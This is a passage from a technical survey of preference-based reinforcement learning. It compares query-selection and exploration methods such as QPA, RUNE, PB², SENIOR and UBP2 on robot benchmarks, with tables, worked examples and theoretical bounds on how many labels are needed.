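Hu and colleagues' method, QPA (query-policy alignment), modifies PEBBLE in about 20 lines of code. It keeps the ten most recent episodes in a separate buffer and picks pairs for the teacher at random from it. Because QPA doesn't measure uncertainty, it needs no ensemble. This saves computing time, and they point out that the saving would matter most for very large reward models, such as those built on language models. A stricter version would collect new episodes with the current policy before each feedback session, but this would require extra environment steps.

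QPA also draws half of each of the critic's training batches from the whole replay buffer, as in PEBBLE, and half from recent episodes, so the critic trains more on steps where the labels have just improved the reward. After 200 episodes on Walker, the last ten make up 5% of the replay buffer. A uniform batch of 1,024 steps contains about 51 steps from those ten episodes, while a half-and-half batch contains about 538. Once the label budget runs out, QPA returns to uniform batches.

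The third change extends SURF's temporal cropping. QPA cuts 20 pairs of shorter clips, 35 to 45 steps long, from each labeled pair in a training batch, while SURF cuts one pair.

### QPA on nine tasks

Hu and colleagues compared QPA with PEBBLE and SURF, which both used disagreement sampling. They gave each method the same number of labels from an ideal teacher and ran it five times per task. The table shows true return on the locomotion tasks and success rate on the robot-arm tasks, with standard deviations.

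| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 | 949 |
| Walker, running | 100 | 234 ± 147 | 400 ± 144 | 468 ± 153 | 832 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 458 ± 169 | 670 ± 302 | 925 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 431 ± 94 | 496 ± 139 | 660 |
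| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 | 503 |
| Door Unlock | 2,000 | 74% ± 38 | 51% ± 38 | 80% ± 38 | 100% |
| Drawer Open | 3,000 | 58% ± 41 | 47% ± 43 | 65% ± 43 | 92% |
| Door Open | 3,000 | 80% ± 40 | 50% ± 42 | 84% ± 15 | 100% |

QPA has the highest average of the three methods on every task. On the robot-arm tasks it leads PEBBLE by 4 to 7 percentage points, but results for the same method usually vary by about 40, so each of these leads is weak evidence on its own. Its lead on all nine tasks is more convincing, since that would happen only about once in 512 attempts if QPA were no better than PEBBLE. However, QPA used a larger recent buffer on the robot-arm tasks, 30 episodes for two of them and 60 for Door Open, so its settings there fit the tasks more closely than the default would have.

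The table also adds to the doubts about SURF, which fell below PEBBLE on six of the nine tasks.

Choosing better pairs cannot make up for having far too few labels. When Hu and colleagues halved the Humanoid's label budget to 5,000, QPA, SURF and PEBBLE all essentially failed to learn to stand, scoring 79, 45 and 28 respectively.

An ablation added QPA's components to PEBBLE one after another. Selecting recent segments helped by itself, and Hu and colleagues consider its combination with half-and-half replay essential. Cropping helped in most cases. Replay alone helped slightly on some tasks, which suggests that part of QPA's advantage does not come from the choice of queries.

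With more labels, spread throughout training, QPA often learned faster than soft actor-critic with the true reward, and it ended with a higher score on Quadruped's running task. Hu and colleagues suspect that the learned reward contains some information about longer-term consequences, which would make it easier to learn from than a step-by-step score, but they did not test this separately.

QPA also learned better than PEBBLE on Cheetah with human labels. Two people answered 100 queries and could skip hard pairs without using up the budget. The agent trained on their labels moved more naturally than agents trained by the scripted teacher, which sometimes rolled over. The true reward on this task counts only forward speed, so the scripted teacher ranked a robot sliding forward on its back above one standing still.

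### Mixing in older clips

Hu and colleagues found that performance on locomotion tasks declined when they drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole replay buffer and the rest from recent episodes. Older clips might contain a better movement that the agent tried once and dropped, but Hu and colleagues argue that sampling them finds a good one only by chance, while every recent clip provides information about the agent's present behavior.

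The QPA paper distinguishes exploration in choosing pairs from the agent's own exploration. QPA still uses soft actor-critic's bonus for random actions, and the agent performed worse without it. The paper argues that the agent should explore widely and the teacher should judge the agent's current behavior.

The recent buffer can also be too small. QPA generally did well with buffers of 5, 10 and 50 episodes, but with 50 it lost its advantage on Quadruped's running task. Shrinking the buffer to 5 did not always help. The researchers suspect that clips from so few episodes resemble one another, which makes the queries less informative. This is again the problem of near-equal clips, and it would probably be worse with a fallible teacher than it was in their experiments.

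Kadokawa and colleagues observed such narrow behavior limiting a method that took all its clips from a single, gradually changing policy. Their results appear to conflict with QPA's, but the two can be reconciled because DAPPER compares clips from separately trained policies. Its clips therefore differ from one another, while most still reflect fairly recent versions of the learned reward. *PB²* (2025) similarly trains several policies side by side and draws its candidate pairs from the recent trajectories of all of them.

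Comparisons of behavior the agent has abandoned may also be useful. A reward model that never learned that rolling is bad could later reward it highly, and the agent might start rolling again. Relabeling would then spread the mistake through the replay buffer. Old comparisons could prevent this, although the decline in QPA's performance suggests that recent clips were more useful on those tasks.

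### PoLiCER

An episode's age is only a rough guide to whether it resembles the current policy's behavior, because the policy may have changed a lot in the last ten episodes, and an older clip may still show what the current policy would do. PoLiCER, the method in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), selects queries by their likelihood under the current policy.

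The likelihood of a segment's actions is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to each of them, and methods usually work with its logarithm:

log-likelihood = log π(a₁ | s₁) + log π(a₂ | s₂) + …

Suppose the policy chooses among a few discrete actions. If it gives each action in a five-step clip a probability of 0.8, the clip's likelihood under the policy is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If the policy has since changed and now gives each of those actions a probability of 0.3, the likelihood is about 0.0024. A selection rule that uses this likelihood can therefore exclude an outdated clip even if it was recorded yesterday, and keep an old one that is still typical of the policy.

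Likelihood defined this way measures how likely the policy is to take the clip's actions in the clip's states, but not whether the policy would reach those states. A clip that begins with Walker balanced in an unusual position could score highly because the policy would make the same movements there, even if it never gets into that position. The likelihoods that Hu and colleagues used to measure misalignment have the same limitation.

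Heo and colleagues also identify a drawback of staying close to the current policy. The guidance can become too local, the models overfit to early feedback, and the value estimates become too high. This could happen in a setup like PEBBLE's on Walker, with ten labels per session and ten sessions. The reward model trains on all its labels at every session, so by the end it has trained for ten rounds on the first ten labels and only one round on the last ten. The first labels cover clips from when the agent was least skilled. If the reward model overrates something in those clips, the critic learns to overrate it and the policy keeps doing it. Selecting clips by their likelihood under that policy then shows the teacher more of the same behavior.

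PoLiCER breaks this cycle by selectively resetting the reward model and its associated critic, using the critic's outputs to decide when. A reset gives a network fresh weights, so it discards what it learned too firmly. The teacher's answers remain in storage, so the fresh reward model can train on early and late labels from the same starting point. STAR's regularization is a milder way to address the same inflation.

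Heo and colleagues report that PoLiCER consistently outperforms earlier methods on locomotion and robot-arm tasks. Resets can undo overconfidence, but they do not widen the range of behavior that the labels cover. *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* argues that work on query selection has neglected this range. A reward model's predictions are reliable for behavior similar to its labeled clips but unreliable for other behavior, including whatever the agent tries next.

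## Exploring with the learned reward

A rule for choosing which pairs of clips to label can only pick from clips the agent has already produced. Once labels arrive, the agent trains on the learned reward and repeats whatever scores highest under it, so its new clips increasingly show one kind of behavior.

Suppose the reward model gives Walker 0.5 per step for a steady shuffle and, after two clumsy attempts, 0.4 for a long stride, although the teacher would prefer the stride once Walker could do it well. The agent keeps shuffling, so the next feedback session compares nearly equal shuffles, and a noisy teacher's answers provide almost no information about them. None of the answers concerns strides, so the 0.4 stays wrong. Soft actor-critic's random actions vary the shuffle, but they seldom produce the many coordinated changes a stride takes. State-entropy pretraining doesn't help either,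 because it ends before the first label.

In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) show a single agent getting stuck in a simulated maze, where the hidden reward rises along the correct corridors. They gave QPA and their own method the same first four labels, and both learned a reward that favored the upper left of the maze. After 20 labels, QPA's agent was still there, while one of the PB² policies had reached the high-reward region. They present this as an observation, not as proof that a single agent must get stuck.

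### RUNE

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add an exploration bonus that depends on the labels. Their method, RUNE, runs on top of PEBBLE with an ensemble of three reward models. The agent trains on

r = (mean of the models' rewards) + β·(standard deviation of the models' rewards)

The first term is the usual learned reward. The second is ensemble disagreement about a single step, and it is high where the labels have not settled what the reward should be. The weight β shrinks over training:

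β = β₀·(1 − ρ)^t

Here t is the training step, β₀ is 0.05, and ρ is 0.001, 0.0001 or 0.00001, whichever worked best. When the reward models change, RUNE recomputes the mean and standard deviation for every step in the replay buffer.

Suppose the three models predict rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for a step. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.245, so at the start of training the agent receives 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.245, or 0.512. If all three models predict 0.51 for a familiar step, the agent receives 0.51 there, so it slightly favors the uncertain step. With ρ at 0.0001, the familiar step has the higher reward after about 2,000 steps if the models' predictions stay the same. If new labels show that 0.8 was right, the mean rises and the agent has a lasting incentive to return to the uncertain step.

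Liang and colleagues limit every reward model's output to between −1 and 1, so the exploration bonus never exceeds about 0.05 per step and mostly affects choices between options that look about equally good. The bonus halves every 693 steps at the fastest decay rate and every 69,000 steps at the slowest. The teacher answers a new batch of questions every 10,000 steps, so at the fastest rate the bonus has practically vanished before the second batch.

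Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, with an ideal scripted teacher and five runs per setting. The table shows the success rate at the end of training. The base algorithm is PEBBLE, except on Button Press, where it is the on-policy Preference PPO.

| Task | Smaller budget | Base | With RUNE | Larger budget | Base | With RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
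| Door Close | 500 | 80% | 100% | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Window Close | 500 | 86% | 99% | 1,000 | 94% | 100% |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 90% | 100% | 4,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 64% | 80% | 5,000 | 66% | 80% |
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 94% | 99% | 10,000 | 98% | 100% |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 80% | 90% | 10,000 | 80% | 100% |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 35% | 51% | 20,000 | 46% | 64% |

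On every task, RUNE with the smaller budget did at least as well as the base algorithm with twice as many labels. But many of the differences depend on only one or two runs. PEBBLE's 80% on Door Close has a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give.

Three other bonuses also made PEBBLE learn faster: for novel states, for disagreement among models that predict the next state, and for errors in predicting the next state. RUNE learned faster than all three. On Door Open, RUNE's learned reward was also closer to the true reward than PEBBLE's, even though Liang and colleagues compared them on states and actions from a random policy, which gave RUNE no particular advantage.

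RUNE has done less well in later comparisons. In the navigation experiments of Driss and colleagues, it scored below PEBBLE at six of eight label budgets. They argue that uncertain regions may have little to do with what the agent can currently do, and that the ensemble is a poor guide to exploration. Three networks trained on the same labels soon produce similar rewards, and the bonus shrinks as their differences do.

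### PB²: several policies at once

PB² uses a single reward model and gets its variety from three policies. One policy, the anchor, trains on the learned reward alone. Each of the other two also receives a bonus for visiting states that set it apart:

r = learned reward + λ·(log q(i | s) − log ⅓)

A classifier q, trained alongside the policies, estimates the probability that state s came from policy i. With three policies, if q assigns a state to policy 2 with probability 0.9, policy 2 receives a bonus of λ(log 0.9 − log ⅓), or about 0.99λ, where λ is 0.25 on locomotion tasks. PB² also normalizes and clips the bonus. A state that all three policies visit equally often earns no bonus. PB² takes this idea from skill discovery and applies it while the teacher is still answering queries.

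A policy could get this bonus by making the agent lie on its back in a way that no other policy does. PB² therefore adds the bonus only while the policy's expected return under the learned reward is at least 90% of the anchor's. If the anchor's expected return is 500, a policy with an expected return of 440 trains on the learned reward alone until it reaches 450.

After each labeling session, PB² copies the anchor's networks to the other policies and switches the bonus off for 5,000 steps, so that all three first adapt to the new reward. It then forms queries by randomly sampling recent clips from all three policies. Every policy acts at each step, so three policies need three times as much simulation as one.

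Driss and colleagues tested very small label budgets on two navigation tasks, with five runs each. The scores are true returns, so higher is better. They are negative in the open arena because the reward there is the negative distance to the goal.

| Task | Labels | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open arena | 4 | −211 | −406 | −324 | −360 |
| Open arena | 6 | −141 | −285 | −156 | −205 |
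| Open arena | 8 | −179 | −235 | −196 | −251 |
| Open arena | 10 | −127 | −112 | −165 | −147 |
| Maze | 8 | 19 | 31 | 33 | 36 |
| Maze | 12 | 85 | 64 | 81 | 58 |
| Maze | 16 | 132 | 116 | 91 | 66 |
| Maze | 20 | 146 | 111 | 98 | 90 |

PB² performed worst of the four methods in the maze with 8 labels, and QPA overtook it in the arena with 10. The standard deviations are large, for example ±45 for PB² and ±55 for QPA in the maze with 12 labels.

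The locomotion results show more clearly that PB² benefits from comparing clips from different policies, which are easier for the teacher to tell apart. The label budgets were 100 for Cheetah and for Walker's walking task, 250 for Walker's running task and 1,000 for Quadruped. With an ideal scripted teacher, PB² and QPA did about equally well. When the teacher answered at random on pairs whose returns differed by less than 10%, PB² reached about 750 on Walker's walking task, against about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. More of the answers were right with PB², which agrees with the DAPPER experiments on separately trained policies.

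Driss and colleagues tested whether an ensemble could supply the same variety by replacing the bonus with three reward models, one for each policy. This version performed much like QPA on the locomotion tasks, which supports their doubts about ensembles. But it clearly beat QPA in the open arena with 4, 6 and 8 labels, so ensembles may still help when there are very few labels.

### SENIOR: clear motion and familiar places

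*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu et al., 2025) changes both the choice of pairs and the reward for robot arms. It first selects clips in which the arm moves, by estimating how densely the gripper's positions cluster within each clip and keeping the 30% of candidate pairs with the lowest density. A clip in which the arm hovers in one place has a high density, so SENIOR drops it even if the reward models disagree about it.

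To pick pairs whose clips move in different directions, it finds each clip's main axis of motion and keeps the remaining pairs with the lowest cosine between the two axes. An axis has no front or back, so two clips of the same movement can have a cosine of 1 or −1, depending on which sign the software assigns. At −1, the formula would wrongly treat them as very different.

The exploration bonus depends on a ratio:

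g = (density of a position in labeled clips) / (density of the position in stored experience)

SENIOR rescales g to the range 0 to 1, multiplies it by a weight that starts at 0.1 and decays as in RUNE, and adds the result to the learned reward. Suppose the arm has to turn a door lock. Positions near the lock have a density of 0.6 in the labeled clips and 0.1 in the agent's experience, so g, the ratio of the two, is 6. At the starting position the densities are 0.3 and 0.6, so g is 0.5. In a corner that no labeled clip shows, g is 0. With the initial weight, the bonuses are 0.1 near the lock, 0.008 at the starting position and 0 in the corner.

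A novelty bonus would favor the corner, and RUNE would favor it if its models disagreed there. SENIOR instead sends the agent to places it seldom visits that appear in clips the teacher has already judged. This keeps exploration near the task, but it cannot reward a movement that passes only through places that appear in no labeled clip. The labeled data also include clips that the teacher rejected, so the density of the labeled data reflects the teacher's preferences only if the sampling leaves those clips out.

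Ni and colleagues tested six Meta-World tasks with an ideal scripted teacher and five runs. They allowed 250 labels on four tasks and 1,000 on Door Open and Door Unlock. After a million steps, PEBBLE with SENIOR averaged 86% success, compared with 53% for PEBBLE alone, 60% for RUNE and 53% for QPA. MRN with SENIOR reached 97%, compared with 54% for MRN alone. On Door Lock, it came close to 100% with 250 labels, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more.

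Both parts of SENIOR helped when the researchers tested them separately. Choosing pairs mattered most on Door Lock, and the exploration bonus mattered most on Handle Press. On Door Lock, SENIOR's agent concentrated its visits around the lock within 200,000 steps, while RUNE's agent did not favor that area.

These gains probably come from clips with more motion covering more of the task, since easier pairs make no difference to an ideal teacher. Whether people label SENIOR's pairs more accurately is untested. Ni and colleagues ran the trained policies on a physical arm to test how well they transferred from simulation. They used the best run of each method, and SENIOR opened a door in 85% of 20 attempts, compared with 55% for the next-best method.

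### UBP2: planning toward what is uncertain

RUNE's bonus changes behavior slowly because the critic and the policy first have to learn from it. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent look ahead instead. UBP2 learns separate ensembles of reward models, dynamics models that predict the next state, and critics that estimate value. It starts with no recorded data, demonstrations or pretrained models.

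Before each move, UBP2 imagines 512 action sequences, usually 7 steps long and on some tasks 11, by running them through the dynamics models. It scores each one by

score = Σ γ^t·(r̄ + λ_r·σ_r + λ_d·σ_d) + γ^H·(Q̄ + λ_q·σ_q)

The sum runs over the H imagined steps. r̄ is the mean predicted reward, and Q̄ is the mean estimated value at the end of the sequence. The σ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics and the value, and UBP2 adjusts their weights λ during training. The planner keeps the 64 best sequences, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats this six times. The agent then takes only the first action and plans again.

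If one sequence has a predicted total of 3.0 and an uncertainty bonus of 0.2, and another has 2.8 and 0.6, the agent follows the second. The agent plans this way only until the label budget runs out, and then an ordinary policy trained on the learned reward takes over.

UBP2 also chooses queries optimistically. It scores each pair of segments by the mean plus the standard deviation of the ensemble's predicted probabilities that the first segment wins. Surprisingly, this rule can rank a pair whose winner is nearly certain above one on which the models disagree. Among the pairs from the comparison of entropy and disagreement, the stride and the fall, with 0.98 from every model, score 0.98, while the shuffle and the hop, with 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, score only 0.745.

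Choosing pairs with a near-certain winner worked better than disagreement and entropy sampling on the difficult tasks that Nabail and colleagues tested. This may be because such pairs usually include a clip of good behavior, and labels on good behavior matter most to an agent that is trying to repeat it.

Nabail and colleagues ran ten Meta-World tasks with segments of 10 steps and budgets from 500 labels for closing a door to 10,000 for using a hammer. They averaged success over all million steps of training, so the results reflect both learning speed and the quality of the final policy. UBP2 averaged 76.1%, MRN 61.6% and RUNE 60.8%. The gap was widest on Drawer Open, where UBP2 averaged 78% and RUNE 36%. RUNE did better on Coffee Button. In two extra tests with camera images, UBP2 beat the methods without a dynamics model on Walker but lost to them on Cheetah.

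Removing one component at a time shows which kinds of uncertainty matter:

| Component removed | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 76.1% |
| Reward uncertainty | 75.5% |
| Value uncertainty | 74.3% |
| Dynamics uncertainty | 69.8% |
| Optimistic choice of pairs | 69.3% |
| All four | 62.6% |

Reward uncertainty, the only kind that RUNE uses, made almost no difference once the other kinds were present. When Nabail and colleagues kept just one kind alongside the optimistic choice of pairs, reward uncertainty was the weakest, at 67.7% compared with 70.8% for dynamics and 72.5% for value. This ranking is tentative because the runs used only five seeds and results varied widely on individual tasks. Still, the agent seems to have gained more from learning the dynamics of its environment than from seeking out states with uncertain reward.

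### Exploring in action and exploring in queries

All four methods encourage the agent to leave the best behavior it has found. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates this kind of exploration from exploration in queries. It found that QPA did worse when some of its queries came from the whole replay buffer, but that test concerned only exploration in queries. The result isn't evidence against a bonus or a planner, which changes which clips exist to be queried.

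| Method | Exploring in action | Clips the teacher sees |
|---|---|---|
| QPA | Soft actor-critic's random actions | Random pairs from recent episodes |
| RUNE | Bonus for reward disagreement | Stored pairs with the most disagreement |
| PB² | Bonus for differing from the other policies | Random pairs from all policies' recent clips |
| SENIOR | Bonus for judged but seldom visited places | Stored pairs with clear, different motion |
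| UBP2 | Planning toward uncertain outcomes | Stored pairs with the highest optimistic score |

New behavior appears in recent clips, so sampling recent clips shows it to the teacher sooner, and the two kinds of advice can support each other. Suppose Walker tries its first long stride in its hundredth episode, and the teacher then compares ten random pairs of clips. If the clips come from all 100 episodes, the chance that at least one of the 20 is from the hundredth is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If they come from the last ten episodes, the chance is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

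The recent buffer also discards episodes quickly. If feedback sessions are 20 episodes apart and the buffer holds ten, half of all episodes leave it before the teacher can see them. The teacher would never judge a stride that the Walker agent tried only once, early in that interval. Exploratory behavior therefore has to last until the next session, and RUNE's bonus lasts that long only at its slower decay rates.

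Theoretical work also combines exploration and label selection. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) treats them as separate steps. It collects batches of trajectory pairs by randomized exploration, then uses optimal experimental design, a statistical method for choosing informative measurements, to decide which pairs to label. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) considers what an agent should compare uncertain actions with as it explores them. A fixed, poor reference policy almost always loses, so each comparison provides little information. If it loses 99% of the time, an answer can provide at most 0.08 bits. The paper's algorithm instead compares each policy with the previous one, so it explores boldly while keeping both sides of the comparison recent.

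Exploration still competes for the label budget, because every label on exploratory behavior is one fewer on the behavior the agent will keep. If PB² draws both clips of a pair at random from its policies, 5/9 of the pairs include a clip from the anchor when there are three policies, but only 9/25 when there are five. Driss and colleagues found that three or four policies worked best on Walker with 100 labels and that five brought no further benefit, which they suggest is because the queries become too thinly spread. PB²'s 90% rule limits this conflict by keeping the exploring policies' performance close to the anchor's.

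Old clips can still be useful. QPA's test drew them at random and covered only locomotion tasks. SENIOR filters stored clips for motion, and it did far better than QPA on robot-arm tasks. The most direct test of both kinds of exploration together is an ablation of PB² that kept the varied policies but stopped restricting queries to recent clips. The full method still did best, but the ablated version was competitive on some tasks.

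## How many comparisons theory says are needed

An agent that learns from comparisons needs both steps in the environment and labels from the teacher. The experiments above fix the number of labels and measure how well the agent performs. Theorists usually fix how good the final policy has to be instead, and prove how many steps and labels are enough to reach it. It helps to count steps and labels separately, because an agent can sometimes replace labels with extra steps, which are usually much easier to get.

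### Twenty answers for a million goals

Suppose the teacher has one of M possible goals in mind and answers every query with "A" or "B". After n answers, there are at most 2ⁿ different records of what the teacher chose. If 2ⁿ is smaller than M, at least two goals lead to the same record, and the agent cannot know which of them the teacher wants. To be sure of the goal, the agent therefore needs

n ≥ log₂ M

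For 1,048,576 goals, the minimum is 20 answers. This limit holds for every method, including one that chooses each query based on all the earlier answers.

An agent reaches this minimum only if every answer rules out half of the remaining goals, which requires clips that divide the goals evenly. Random attempts at the sparse ten-step lock don't divide them evenly, because nearly every pair is a tie.

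Noise raises the minimum number of comparisons. With the noisy teacher from earlier, a comparison with a gap of 0.1 provides 0.0018 bits, so 20 bits takes about 11,000 answers. At four seconds each, a person would need about 12 hours. With a gap of 3, a comparison provides 0.72 bits, so 20 bits takes 28 answers, or less than two minutes.

The agent only has to tell apart goals that call for different behavior. For example, labels don't determine the reward's baseline, but *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that the baseline doesn't affect which policy is best.

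The minimum also grows slowly with the complexity of the reward. If a reward is a weighted sum of 24 features and each weight has ten distinguishable values, there are 10²⁴ possible rewards, and 80 answers could in principle identify the right one. An algorithm with a guarantee needs many more answers, partly because the answers are noisy and it has to find its own clips.

### Collecting every clip before asking

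Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound on the number of labels needed by an algorithm that finishes exploring before the teacher answers anything. The exploration is reward-agnostic, meaning it uses no information about the reward, so the same clips can be used to learn many different rewards. A workshop version is titled *How to Query Human Feedback Efficiently in RL?*

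The algorithm, REGIME, assumes that the reward at step h is a weighted sum of d features:

r(s, a) = θ₁·φ₁(s, a) + θ₂·φ₂(s, a) + … + θ_d·φ_d(s, a)

The agent knows the features φ, which might be forward speed and torso height, but not the weights θ, which can differ from step to step. REGIME then works as follows:

1. It learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, without any reward.
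2. It uses the model to choose N pairs of policies that differ in their features, and runs each pair once in the real environment.
3. The teacher labels all N pairs of trajectories, which can happen in parallel.
4. REGIME fits the weights to the labels with the Bradley-Terry model and outputs the policy with the highest learned return.

To choose the pairs, it gives each one a score:

score = xᵀ·Σ⁻¹·x

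Here x is the difference between the two policies' expected feature totals. Σ is a matrix that starts as λ times the identity and grows by x·xᵀ whenever REGIME chooses a pair. A pair scores highly if its features differ a lot in a direction that the earlier pairs have not covered.

Suppose there are two features, speed and height, and three policies with feature totals of (3, 1) for running, (0, 1) for standing and (0, 0) for lying down. With λ = 1, the scores develop like this:

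| Pair | Difference x | Score at the start | After choosing run and lie | After also choosing run and stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run and lie | (3, 1) | 10 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Run and stand | (3, 0) | 9 | 1.64 | 0.62 |
| Stand and lie | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.91 | 0.66 |

REGIME first picks running and lying, which differ the most. The teacher's preference between them can't show whether speed or height mattered, so REGIME next picks running and standing, which differ only in speed. Unlike a novelty reward on raw states, REGIME ignores new ways of kicking on the floor unless they change the features.

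### The label bound

Zhan and colleagues prove that the final policy is good enough, with high probability, if the number of labels N is at least

N = C·λ·κ²·B²·R²·H⁴·d²·log(1/δ) / ε²

where C stands for a constant and some logarithmic factors, and the other symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ε | The largest acceptable gap between the final policy's return and the best policy's |
| δ | The acceptable probability that the guarantee fails |
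| d | The number of features |
| H | The number of steps in a trajectory |
| R | An upper limit on the length of the feature vector at each step |
| B | An upper limit on the length of the weight vector at each step |
| λ | The starting value in Σ, at least 4·H·R² |
| κ | One divided by the slope of the logistic curve where it is flattest |

If no trajectory earns more than r_max in total, the definition gives κ = 2 + e^(r_max) + e^(−r_max). (The paper prints 2·r_max in the exponents, but its later discussion uses r_max.) For an r_max of 3, κ is about 22, and for an r_max of 10 it is about 22,000. The teacher picks the better clip more than 99.9% of the time whether the reward gap between the clips is 8 or 10, so such answers give very little information about the size of the gap. The bound allows for the worst case, in which the agent must learn the weights from such pairs.

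Halving ε quadruples the number of labels needed. This matches the earlier arithmetic, where the information in an answer about a small gap is proportional to the square of the gap.

The number of states does not appear in the bound. In an environment with |S| states and |A| actions, and leaving out B, R and H, REGIME needs on the order of

trajectory pairs: (|S|²·|A|·d + κ²·d²) / ε²

labels: κ²·d² / ε²

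With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 10 features and a κ of 22, the algorithm would need about 2,000 times as many trajectory pairs as labels. An earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) asks the teacher for a label in every round, so it uses as many labels as trajectories. Step 1 saves labels because learning how the environment works takes many trajectories but no labels.

### Why covering the features is enough

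The return of a policy is its expected feature totals multiplied by the weights. To compare two policies, the agent therefore needs accurate weights only in the direction in which their features differ. REGIME adds the pair with the highest score, which lowers the scores in that direction. After N pairs, the highest remaining score is roughly H·d / N, since there are H·d weights to learn. With enough pairs, the labels are therefore informative in every direction in which two policies differ a lot.

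The remaining error in the estimated gap between any two policies is the uncertainty about the weights, roughly κ·√(H·d), times the square root of that score. The product is κ·H·d / √N, and setting it equal to ε gives N = κ²·H²·d² / ε². One factor of d in the bound comes from the number of directions to cover, and the other from the number of weights to estimate. Under the learned weights, the chosen policy looks at least as good as the truly best one, so if the estimated gap between them is off by at most ε, the chosen policy is at most ε worse.

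REGIME collects all its labels at once, which worked poorly for Christiano and colleagues, but its batch covers every difference in features that any policy can produce.

Zhan and colleagues also study a teacher who compares two actions in the same state instead of two trajectories. The bound then depends on how much reward a single action can lose if the agent acts perfectly afterward. If that loss is at most 1 while a trajectory's reward can reach 10, κ falls from about 22,000 to 5. But the teacher has to predict what would follow each action under the best policy, which isn't necessary when comparing trajectories.

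### Asking while learning

Other algorithms ask for labels as they learn, so the policies they explore can depend on earlier answers. Theorists often evaluate these algorithms by regret, which adds up how far each policy the agent tried fell short of the best one. Regret includes shortfalls during learning, while ε concerns only the final policy.

Many of these algorithms rely on optimism. They keep every reward function that is plausible given the labels and choose the policy that would do best under the most favorable one. They can have good label bounds, but nobody knows how to run them efficiently. Ordinary planning can work backward from the last step because a return is a sum of single-step rewards. The scores that measure uncertainty about whole trajectories are not such sums, so the agent would have to search among the policies themselves. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, there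 are already 2¹⁰⁰ of them. REGIME needs the same kind of search to choose its pairs, so its bound shows how many labels are enough but does not provide a practical way to choose which pairs to label.

In *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, Wu and Sun (2023) avoid the search by adding random noise. In each round, their algorithm fits the reward weights to the labels and adds Gaussian noise to the weights, with more noise in directions the labels have not covered. It adds similar noise to its value estimates. Because the noisy reward is still a sum over steps, ordinary planning can find the best policy for it. Sometimes the noise makes an untried behavior look better than it is, so the agent tries it.

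The agent runs the new policy and the one from the previous round, then decides whether to ask about the two trajectories. It draws two sets of weights, θ and θ′, from the noisy distribution and computes

average of |gap in reward under θ − gap in reward under θ′|

It asks the teacher only if this average exceeds a threshold η. The rule resembles ensemble disagreement, but it compares gaps in reward instead of predicted probabilities, so it avoids the bias toward near-equal pairs that the steep middle of the logistic curve causes.

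The threshold sets the exchange rate between labels and mistakes. Over T rounds, if we count only T and η, the average shortfall per round is about η and the number of labels about 1/η², as long as η is at least 1/√T. For a million rounds:

| Threshold η | Average shortfall per round | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |

At the lowest threshold, the teacher answers in every round. Wu and Sun cite a lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues (2023), who proved that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off in every environment.

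The table leaves out enormous factors. One term in the regret bound is d^8.5 × H^5.5, which is 10¹⁴ for ten features and ten steps. Regret in such a task is at most 20 per round, so the bound guarantees nothing until the agent has played trillions of rounds. Wu and Sun say the dependence on d and H may be loose, so this number of rounds reflects the proof more than the algorithm's likely behavior.

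Schlaginhaufen and colleagues reduce some of these factors. Their version for finding a good final policy needs about κ·d³ / ε² labels. It has κ instead of κ² because they bound the error in the weights more tightly. With a κ of 22 and ten features, this is 22,000 / ε² labels, compared with 49,000 / ε² for REGIME. At the same κ, REGIME would need fewer labels if there were more than 22 features. These comparisons ignore the hidden factors.

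Their variant with optimal experimental design also doesn't need the teacher to answer in every round. It collects trajectory pairs until a measure of the information in them has grown by a fixed factor, then asks for labels. If that factor is 2, with ten features of length at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a million rounds involve at most about 300 labeling sessions. In a simulation where a cart had to balance a pole and a program supplied the labels, this variant performed best and needed significantly fewer labels than asking about every pair. Its performance came close to that of an agent trained on the true reward. However, the worst-case theory doesn't guarantee this reduction in labels, and balancing a pole is a simple task.

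### Kernels and final policies in 2026

A weighted sum of a few known features is a narrow class of rewards. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, extend the theory to rewards and dynamics described by a kernel, a formula for how similar two state-action pairs are. The result is like a linear model with infinitely many features, in which later features matter less and less. How quickly they fade depends on

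b = 1 + 2·ν / m

where ν measures how smooth the functions are and m is the number of inputs. The learner receives one label per round, for a pair of trajectories, and uses random noise to explore.

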